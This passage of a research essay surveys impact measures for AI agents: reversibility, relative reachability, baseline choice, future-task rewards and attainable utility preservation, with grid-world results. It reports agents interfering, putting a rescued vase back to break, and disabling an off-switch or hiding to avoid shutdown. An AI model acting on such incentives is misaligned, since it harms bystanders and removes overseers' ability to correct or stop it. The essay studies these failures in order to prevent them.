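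The formula also assumes that the agent would take the best route back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) instead estimates reversibility by recording how often an agent returns to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps. An agent that could easily go back but never does would get a low score. This measure may give the better forecast when people are involved. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on a project that an agency had approved without a proper environmental review. Breyer worried that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built, so a later review might change nothing even if demolition were possible.

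### Impossible, too costly, or undone well enough

*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", which apply to different kinds of things and may or may not include a value judgment. For an agent deciding which options to keep open, it matters whether returning to an earlier state is physically impossible, whether it is possible but would take too many resources, and whether the agent can restore everything that matters without restoring that exact state.

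Undiscounted reachability detects only whether returning to an earlier state has become impossible, not how much returning costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent. Putting an item in the cart costs at most 1 to undo. To undo an order that has already shipped, the agent must return the item for 10, search for it again for 1 and put it back in the cart for 1, for a total of 12. The item may also become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, so the cost has no upper limit. But the agent would succeed eventually, so an undiscounted measure counts placing the order as fully reversible.

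Economists also count sunk costs as irreversible. Sunstein explains that buying a computer is partly irreversible because it resells for less than its purchase price. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines reversibility as the reciprocal of the direct cost of going back, so a cost of 12 gives a reversibility of 1/12. If going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

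An agent may also be able to make up for an act that it cannot reverse exactly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls such an act compensable if a further act can bring about an acceptable state. In a database experiment in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), creating a table and then deleting it left behind an empty internal table. Most users would not care, but the database would fail a test for exact restoration.

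Removing the effects of an agent's act is not always the same as returning the world to its earlier state, and exact restoration can do damage. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and somebody else then added to it. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original file but erased the other person's work. Merging the changes preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs.

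### The same act in different models

In a world model that tracks content, the archive can undo a shredding by printing the file again. In a model that tracks originals, the printout is a new object, so the reversibility of shredding is zero. The two models may include the same physical facts about paper and scanners, but they differ in which states count as the same.

Sunstein describes a similar dispute about nature. Some environmental philosophers value a wild river partly for its origins and history, so they would not consider an artificial watercourse an adequate substitute. On that view, engineers who rebuild the river's shape have not restored the river people valued.

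*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) gives an exact example of this from physics. Gas fills both sides of a partitioned box at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition, and the gases mix. If the two sides held different gases, separating them again requires some change outside the box, such as lowering a weight. If they held the same gas, replacing the partition restores the original state without any such change, because thermodynamics describes a gas by a few quantities, such as composition, volume and energy, and none of these has changed. But if "restore" meant returning each molecule to its original side, no apparatus could do it for identical gases, because nothing distinguishes the molecules that started on one side from those that started on the other.

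A better model can therefore show an agent that a change it thought was hard to reverse is easy to reverse. Suppose an agent believes that a partition in a box separates two different gases, then discovers that they are one gas with two names. It had expected mixing to be hard to undo, but now it only has to put the partition back. Similarly, an agent managing an archive might treat the "master copy" of each report as irreplaceable and the "file copy" as a spare. If it learns that both copies came from the same printer on the same day and only the labels on their folders differ, it can replace a lost master by moving a label. This assumes that nobody cared about the label itself.

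A better model can also reveal a loss that nobody noticed. Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon that behave identically except that one dissolves in an element nobody has discovered yet. Someone who happened to have a pure sample of each could mix them today and think that nothing had changed. After the element was discovered, they could learn that the samples had been different and that mixing them had lost the separation. An agent can lose options in this way even if it avoids every act its current model classes as irreversible.

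### One vase or a hundred

Even within a single world model, knowing whether an act is reversible is not enough to decide whether the agent should take it. A rule that forbids irreversible acts would forbid making an omelette, because a broken egg can't be restored. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so that a large enough benefit can justify an irreversible act. The penalty compares the agent's present state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

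The simplest penalty is unreachability,

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer reach the baseline state. An agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has already incurred the full penalty, so it has no reason to avoid breaking the other ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead. It averages the loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

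$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. Because of the maximum with zero, states that have become easier to reach do not offset those that have become harder to reach. The measure therefore differs from a count of remaining options. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might be able to reach as many states as before, but it would still be penalized for losing access to the states with sushi.

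Unreachability and relative reachability were both tested in the Box environment, a small grid world in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives the corner route a larger penalty because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

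The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. On a scale from 0 for the corner route to 1 for the safe route, agents with no penalty or the unreachability penalty scored 0, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best one for each measure, averaged over 20 runs, so the failure of unreachability was not due to a badly chosen strength. The result held for all three baselines they tried, but only in one tiny world. The method compares all pairs of states, which is not feasible in larger worlds.

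The choice of model matters even here. If the model tracked only the box's position and not which side the agent was on, pushing the box to the right would be fully reversible, and undiscounted unreachability would correctly distinguish the two routes.

Relative reachability also solves the vase problem only in part. Take a room with a hundred vases and a model that tracks only which of them are intact. At first the agent can reach all $2^{100}$ combinations, since it can break any vases it likes. Each broken vase rules out half of the combinations that were left, so breaking $k$ vases gives an undiscounted penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$:

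| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Share of vases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

Breaking one vase no longer gets about the same score as breaking a hundred, but breaking ten still does. The measure in the last column avoids this by checking separately whether each vase can still be intact. This works because somebody has decided that individual vases matter rather than combinations of them.

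### The triviality problem

A designer could choose a world model in which almost any act is reversible, or one in which no act is. The designer can make a detailed model coarser by giving several states the same label. Undoing an act then means reaching any state with the same label as the original. Returning to the exact original state still counts, so merging states can raise an act's reversibility but never lower it, provided the two models agree about what each action does. If every state has the same label, every act is perfectly reversible. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* rules out such a model as ridiculous and requires only that a model can represent what people care about.

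At the other extreme, if the model's states include the time, every act is irreversible, including waiting, because no agent can return to an earlier time. Sunstein says the same of ordinary choices, because somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. He argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it, and that every act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough.

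Adding a clock does not by itself defeat relative reachability, because an agent that does nothing loses the past too. A complete record of the past does. Suppose each state includes everything that has happened so far, and the baseline is the state that would have followed from doing nothing. Once the agent acts, it can no longer reach any state in which it did nothing at that moment, while the states it can now reach were never reachable from the baseline. The penalty then becomes

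$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} R(s'_t;s),$$

which does not depend on what the agent did. Lifting a finger would score the same as burning down the archive. A very detailed physical model could have nearly the same effect, since any movement disturbs the air and the disturbance spreads. *Low impact*, an article on limiting the effects of AI systems, raises this worry about models built from quantum fields, in which a measure of change might always be at its maximum.

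Anyone applying a rule against irreversible acts must choose which differences count, and that choice already reflects values. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston held that we should not disturb an ecosystem if we could not later "put it back as it was", but his maxim does not specify which respects matter. Buhr and colleagues found 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility was important, and about three quarters of them did not define either term. They conclude that "irreversible" has become partly evaluative in environmental research, where it often serves as a warning. They also distinguish changes that are irreversible only on human timescales from those, such as extinction, that are irreversible outright.

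Courts avoid the triviality problem by requiring more than irreversibility. To get a preliminary injunction (an order that stops an activity while the case continues), a plaintiff in the United States has to show that irreparable harm is likely. Sunstein adds that the harm must also be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions.

Some US appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable, except when an injunction would itself cause such harm, for example by closing a logging road that workers needed to remove diseased trees. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. It also said that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it. Courts can work this way because judges are allowed to use their own sense of what is serious,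 but an agent that is unsure of its values has less basis for judging how serious a harm is.

### Choosing which differences count

One reply is to measure the cost of undoing an action instead of asking whether it can be undone. This removes the sharp line between reversible and irreversible acts and lets a designer set a budget. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the cost of recovery is guaranteed to stay below a small limit, and otherwise ask a person first. But that cost depends on what the agent has to recover. If a file is shredded and only the text matters, printing another copy costs almost nothing, but no amount of money would bring back the original. The model therefore has to specify which differences matter before the cost of recovery can be measured.

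Written rules for classifying acts do not fully settle whether an act is reversible either. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of the ratings. Only 75 of the 148 tools he rated stayed in the same class, and 67 moved to a higher one. The differences were partly about whether outsiders might have seen the result and who could restore the earlier state. The review provides little evidence of how well independent judges would agree, because Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

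Another reply is to avoid any act that is irreversible in at least one candidate model. This gives a sensible answer in the archive, where shredding is reversible in the content model but not in the originals model, so the agent leaves the papers alone. But if someone adds a model that tracks the position of every speck of dust, the agent could not even open a box. Extra detail can only make acts less reversible, so the most detailed model would determine which acts are allowed. The agent could not dismiss that model as improbable, because a more detailed model may well be more accurate. To exclude it, the agent would have to judge that nobody cares about the dust. The rule also does not protect distinctions that no candidate model contains, such as the two kinds of argon.

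People care about some states more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in the average and learning the weights from human feedback. An agent could weight features of a state in the same way. Suppose the archive agent uses its credences as weights, with 0.7 for the text remaining readable and 0.3 for the originals surviving. The penalty is then 0.3 for scanning and shredding the papers, 1 for burning them unscanned, and 0 for moving a box or disturbing some dust. These weights do not reflect how bad each loss would be, so they cannot replace the payoffs in the earlier calculation.

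A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that weights leave a more basic danger in place. An agent that tries to keep the world close to the course it would otherwise have taken might intervene on a massive scale to cancel the side effects of its own existence. The objection is strongest against penalties for any departure from a single course of events. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, but if the baseline is badly chosen, an agent may still take extreme measures to prevent those losses.

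Weighting still requires some knowledge of values, but less than a complete goal would. To give the originals some weight, the agent only needs to know that "record" might refer to them, not whether it does.

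## The state against which lost options are measured

The penalties in the previous section compare the agent's present state with a baseline state, $s'_t$, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which baseline the designer picks. Suppose the archive keeps its papers in a damp basement, where mould will ruin them within five years. If the agent leaves them there, the ruined originals count as a loss when the baseline is the state on the day the agent took charge, but not when it is the state that would have come about without the agent.

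Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines. The starting state, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began. Inaction from the start, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Inaction at the last step, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In their experiments, doing nothing is a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

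### The starting state

The starting state works as a baseline if the agent causes every change. Otherwise, it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. The Sushi test shows this in a small grid world with a restaurant's conveyor belt. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the sushi when the dish reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt on the way adds no moves.

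Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. That counts as a loss when measured against the starting state, so an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi away to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The agent averaged 0 over 20 runs, on a scale where 0 means taking the sushi and 1 means leaving it. With either inaction baseline it scored close to 1, because the diner would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

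An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to take or avoid the sushi, so this test shows only that the penalty can make an agent prefer one of two equally good routes. The unreachability penalty did not cause interference even when measured from the starting state, but only because the agent could never restore that exact state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence.

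Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, drop the starting-state baseline because it encourages stagnation, which seems undesirable in the real world. An archive agent that used this baseline would have a reason to stop donors from taking back papers they had only lent.

### Inaction from the start

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. That world differs slightly from one in which the agent is on but idle, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

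With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent has no reason to stop changes that would have happened without it, but it may have a reason to undo its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With this baseline and a discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, and it gave the agent a score of 0. With either of the other two baselines, the agent rescued the vase and left it off the belt.

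The agent put the vase back because the vase breaks in the baseline, the world where the agent does nothing. While the vase is intact, states with a broken vase are a few steps further from the real world than from the baseline. With discounting, that extra distance counts as a loss, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step until it lets the vase break. Without discounting, relative reachability caused no offsetting, because the agent could still break the vase at any time and so had lost no options. That version also worked well in the Sushi and Box tests. But penalizing every change in options, including gains, again led the agent to put the vase back.

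Offsetting could do far more damage outside a grid world. *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been otherwise. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can hurt people who have since come to rely on it. Suppose the archive agent once gave a box of letters to a local museum, which then built an exhibition around them. The archive is missing a box compared with a world in which the agent never acted, so the agent has a reason to take the box back.

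### Inaction at the last step

If the baseline branches off just before the latest action, the agent is penalized once for each change, at the same moment as it collects any reward for it. It faces no later penalty for the change, so it has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent places a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalized.

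Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing two predicted futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the agent's present state and the other from the baseline state, and in both the agent does nothing from then on. The value of a state $s$ as a starting point for reaching some target $x$ becomes

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_k; x),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction and $R$ is reachability as before. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, undiscounted reachability and a target that needs the vase whole. Suppose the agent puts the vase on the belt and could still pull it off at this step and the next, after which it breaks. The sum has only two terms, so the value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent had left the vase where it was, the value would be 1. The loss of 0.81 counts against the agent as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

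Rollouts have their own weakness because they assume the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout predicts that it will fall, because the agent cannot plan its landing.

A more basic failure appears in the Door example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent incurs a penalty that is the same whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and leaving the door open adds no penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in the baseline,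 and the agent has a reason to close the door.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should not put the vase back, because saving the vase was the task. None of the three baselines distinguishes between these cases.

The 2020 paper suggests keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and using the task reward to make the distinction. The agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for taking it off the belt, and would lose that reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to ignore harmful side effects. Many tasks also have no state that marks their completion, and an agent that keeps earning rewards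 after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal graph of the environment to find the consequences of reaching the goal, and forbid the agent to interfere with only those consequences. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

A designer could also limit how far back the comparison goes. In the LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so that a rescued vase becomes part of the default. Naiff and Goel consider having the agent plan a whole series of actions over a fixed window and compare that plan with doing nothing for the same period. A robot fetching groceries would then close the door behind it, but the archive agent would not reclaim the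 museum's letters. The comparison would still miss harm that occurs after the window ends.

### Preparing for an unknown future task

The 2020 paper also gives a reason to care about lost options. After the current task, we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and we don't yet know what. An agent with an ambiguous goal is in a similar position, because its future task depends on which interpretation of the goal is right.

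The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being well placed to carry out possible future tasks. In the simplest version, each task $i$ is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. If the agent would need $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from state $s$, the value of $s$ for that task is $V_i(s) = E\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$. An agent that is in state $s$ at time $T$ earns an auxiliary reward of

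$$\beta D\,\bigl[F(0)V_0(s) + F(1)V_1(s) + F(2)V_2(s) + \cdots\bigr].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at each step. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes an ordinary reward for reversibility.

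On its own, the reward encourages interference, since eaten sushi cannot be used in any future task. The paper uses a two-state world to show how strong this incentive can be. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and can never return. The agent can act to keep the world in the first state, from which both states remain reachable. It will do so whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task requires the first and the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent keeps the world in the first state unless the future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require the second.

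To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing until time $T$. Both agents then head for the same target, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. If it needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. If the reference agent can never complete a task, that task is worth nothing regardless of what the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

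This provably prevents interference. Because $\max(n,n')$ is never less than $n'$, no task can be worth more than $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that does nothing is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly $\gamma^{n'}$ for every task at every step. No other policy can collect more auxiliary reward, so the agent has no reason to depart from the default except to carry out its current task. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability measured against inaction from the start.

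The proof no longer holds when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent that does nothing ends up with an intact vase 90% of the time, and so, independently, does the reference agent. Ignoring travel times, both agents can complete a task that needs the vase in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Guarding the vase raises this to 90%, so the agent has a reason to get in the person's way. Exposing both agents to the same random events would fix the problem, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

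The paper tested the method in five grid worlds. The first is a version of Sushi in which taking the dish requires a longer route to the goal. The second has a vase on the shortest path, and the third is the Box world from the previous section. In the other two, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it cannot retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted behaviours per episode at the end of training. The exact method calculates the auxiliary reward from the states the agent has explored, while the approximate method estimates it with a small neural network.

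| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

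Without the reference agent, the exact method took the sushi in every episode, even though this meant a detour. This is stronger evidence of interference than the earlier test, in which both routes were equally long. The reference agent makes no difference in the other four worlds, where only the agent changes anything. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reversibility reward was lost in any case and did not protect the boxes. Only the approximate method could scale up, and with three coins it still caused about one side effect per episode. None of the five worlds tests for offsetting, which this method leaves to the task reward.

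### What counts as doing nothing

All the inaction baselines require the agent to know what doing nothing means. It could mean that nobody switched the agent on, that it takes an idle action or, if it produces text, that it outputs an empty string. A change of ontology can separate meanings that used to coincide. Suppose the archive agent runs a dehumidifier in the basement. Its old model had a single idle action, but its new model distinguishes sending no new command from sending no signal at all. Without a new command, the dehumidifier keeps running and the papers survive, but without any signal it shuts down after an hour and they rot.

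The comparison may also stop working when the AI changes its model of the world. *Low impact* considers a penalty on how far atoms move from where they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If the AI then adopts a model that contains quarks but no atoms, the penalty falls to zero for every act. As a partial answer, Armstrong and Levinstein would compare the world where the AI acts with the one where it does nothing on millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent does not need to know what a stock exchange is, because the measurement can be whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. This protects the comparison from some changes of ontology, but only for losses that affect the measurements, and shredding a basement of old papers might not change any of them.

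The comparison also depends on which actions are counted as available. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car spared Bob a worse crash. Bob believes he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. In a model that includes alerting him as a third action, the car left him worse off than it had to.

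Even when "doing nothing" is clearly defined, comparing the agent's actions with it can miss damage that somebody else would otherwise have done. Suppose a contractor will shred the papers tomorrow unless the agent shreds them today. The papers are gone either way, so the agent destroys nothing relative to inaction. *Low impact* describes two AIs that each stand ready to take over the other's task. Each can regard its own impact as almost nil, even though their combined impact is very large.

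Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. Beckers and colleagues solve it by holding some facts fixed at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the contractor shredded nothing and remove the agent's act, the papers survive, so the agent caused their loss. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, warn against doing this every time. If somebody acts to prevent a worse outcome, the comparison should include that outcome. An agent that sacrifices one mouldy box to save the rest should get credit for the boxes it saved.

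### The default course or a standard

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should describe what happens by default or a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) favor the default, even if it is bad, because the agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. Lindner and colleagues favor a safe policy. The difference matters most when the agent is already in control of something. If a driver lets go of the wheel on a winding road, the car crashes. Almost anything else the driver does looks harmless compared with that default, and the 2018 paper notes that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't help if the agent took over while the car was moving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to specify the equivalent for each kind of task.

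The same disagreement appears in work on defining harm. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which the user of the definition chooses to suit the question. Beckers and colleagues measure it against a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an act harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level and worse off than they would have been under some alternative. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip, even though the causes and effects are the same. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never harm a patient, even one who has a severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that in this case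 we should compare with giving no treatment.

The choice of default does not affect what an agent should do if it simply maximises expected value. Richens and colleagues prove that an act's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. Changing the default therefore shifts every act's score by the same amount, and the best act stays the same. The default matters when the agent gives harm extra weight, for example by maximising $U - \lambda h$, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is positive. Penalties for lost options have a similar effect, since they count losses but usually not gains.

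The damp basement shows how much can depend on it. Let the agent's credences be 0.7 for content and 0.3 for originals, as before, and let losing the originals cost 20 if they count, whether through shredding or mould. Scanning and shredding gains 10 if content counts, and keeping the papers dry for the first period costs 1. Expected harm is then the average shortfall from whichever comparison we choose:

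| | Compared with letting the papers rot | Compared with papers that stay dry at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, then shred now | 0 | 6 |
| Let the papers rot | 0 | 6 |
| Pay to keep them dry | 0.7 | 1 |

If harm is measured against letting the papers rot, the only harmful act is paying to save them, because the money is wasted if only their content matters. If harm is measured against keeping the papers dry, shredding and neglect are equally harmful, and paying for storage does the least harm.

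Measuring lost options against a standard therefore reveals neglect that measuring them against the default course would miss. But setting the standard requires judging what ought to be preserved, which the archive agent is uncertain about. A demanding standard also gives the agent a reason to interfere again. If the sushi ought to survive, the agent should take it from the diner. Using the default course requires less knowledge of values, and it keeps an uncertain agent from taking charge of everything it might one day care about.

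An agent could measure losses against a standard for things in its care and against the default course for everything else. This follows the reasoning in one of Richens and colleagues' examples, where a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a bystander who gives no treatment only fails to help. Such an agent would leave the sushi to the diner but would not treat letting go of the wheel as harmless. The archive agent can often tell what is in its care before it knows what "record" means. The papers in the basement are its responsibility under either reading, so it should count mould as a loss and pay for the dehumidifier while it looks for an answer.

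## Keeping many possible goals attainable

Besides a baseline to compare its position with, an agent needs to know how much each lost option matters. The measures described so far mostly compare states, but losing access to a state matters only if some plausible goal would have given the agent a reason to go there. An agent that is unsure of its values can therefore ask how well it could still achieve each goal it might turn out to have.

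### Preference for flexibility

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people must choose before they know what they will want, since at least *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962). *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one.

Suppose somebody is booking a restaurant for tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that they will feel like fish, in which case fish is worth 10 to them and steak 4. Otherwise fish is worth 2 and steak 10. A restaurant that serves only fish is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and one that serves only steak is worth 6.4. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner can order whichever dish they want on the day. In general, if each possible taste $s$ has probability $p_s$ and utility function $U_s$,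 a menu $M$ is worth

$$W(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} U_s(x).$$

The maximum comes before the average, as in the value of waiting and learning, so a menu is never worth less than a smaller menu it contains, and a menu that combines two others can be worth more than either. If the diner were sure of their taste, a menu would be worth only as much as its best item, and a combined menu could not be worth more than the better of the two. The number of items does not matter in itself, since a third dish that the diner would never order adds no value.

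The formula needs a list of possible tastes, and an agent that expects its ontology to change may not be able to write one. Nehring (1999) links the preference for flexibility to unforeseen contingencies, where people expect their preferences to change for reasons they cannot yet describe. This gives such an agent a reason to want flexibility, but not a way to choose which options to keep.

The weights are also a problem, because choices between menus cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about those tastes, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. If we halve the probability of a taste and double its utilities, the product in the formula stays the same. An archive agent with a 30% credence that shredding would reduce utility by 20 has the same reason to keep the papers as one with a 60% credence that it would reduce utility by 10. *Contingent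 preference for flexibility* (2013), the published version of Sadowski's paper, avoids this problem by letting people receive information that changes their credences but not the utilities attached to each taste, so any change in their preferred menu must come from the credences.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) develops attainable utility preservation (AUP), a related method for artificial agents. The designer gives the agent a reward $R$ for its task and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue the auxiliary goals, but it receives a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them.

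Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward that the agent could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued only goal $i$ from then on. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes over all the auxiliary goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|.$$

The method then divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve those goals after doing nothing:

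$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

The agent's reward for each action is then its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the scaled penalty, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose the agent could get 10 for one auxiliary goal and 30 for another if it did nothing, and an action would change these to 8 and 33. The penalty is 2 + 3 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 30 = 40, so the scaled penalty is 0.125. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.08.

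Because of the scaling, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty, but adding a positive constant to every reward lowers it, since the scale increases and the differences don't. Turner and colleagues mention that dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead would avoid this.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and loosely reflects how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Some values of $\lambda$ rule out whole classes of actions. For example, if finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale. A task reward of 1 then leaves the agent with $1 - \lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

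Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, even though a longer menu is never a disadvantage in the restaurant example. They do so because the designers must remain able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

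### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, with episodes of at most 20 steps. By default they used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about what the designers wanted. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused an unwanted side effect, the researchers recorded a performance penalty of 2 that the agent never saw.

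Each world tests for a different side effect. In Options, the agent can wedge a crate into a corner, as in the Box world described earlier. In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth. In Correction, it shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and it should leave the switch alone even though it then cannot finish its task. Offset is the conveyor belt with the vase, where the agent should not put the vase back after rescuing it. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should not block it.

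The table compares AUP to relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and variants that each change one part of AUP. All use a perfect model to plan nine steps ahead, except the agent with no penalty and "model-free" AUP, which learn by trial and error.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
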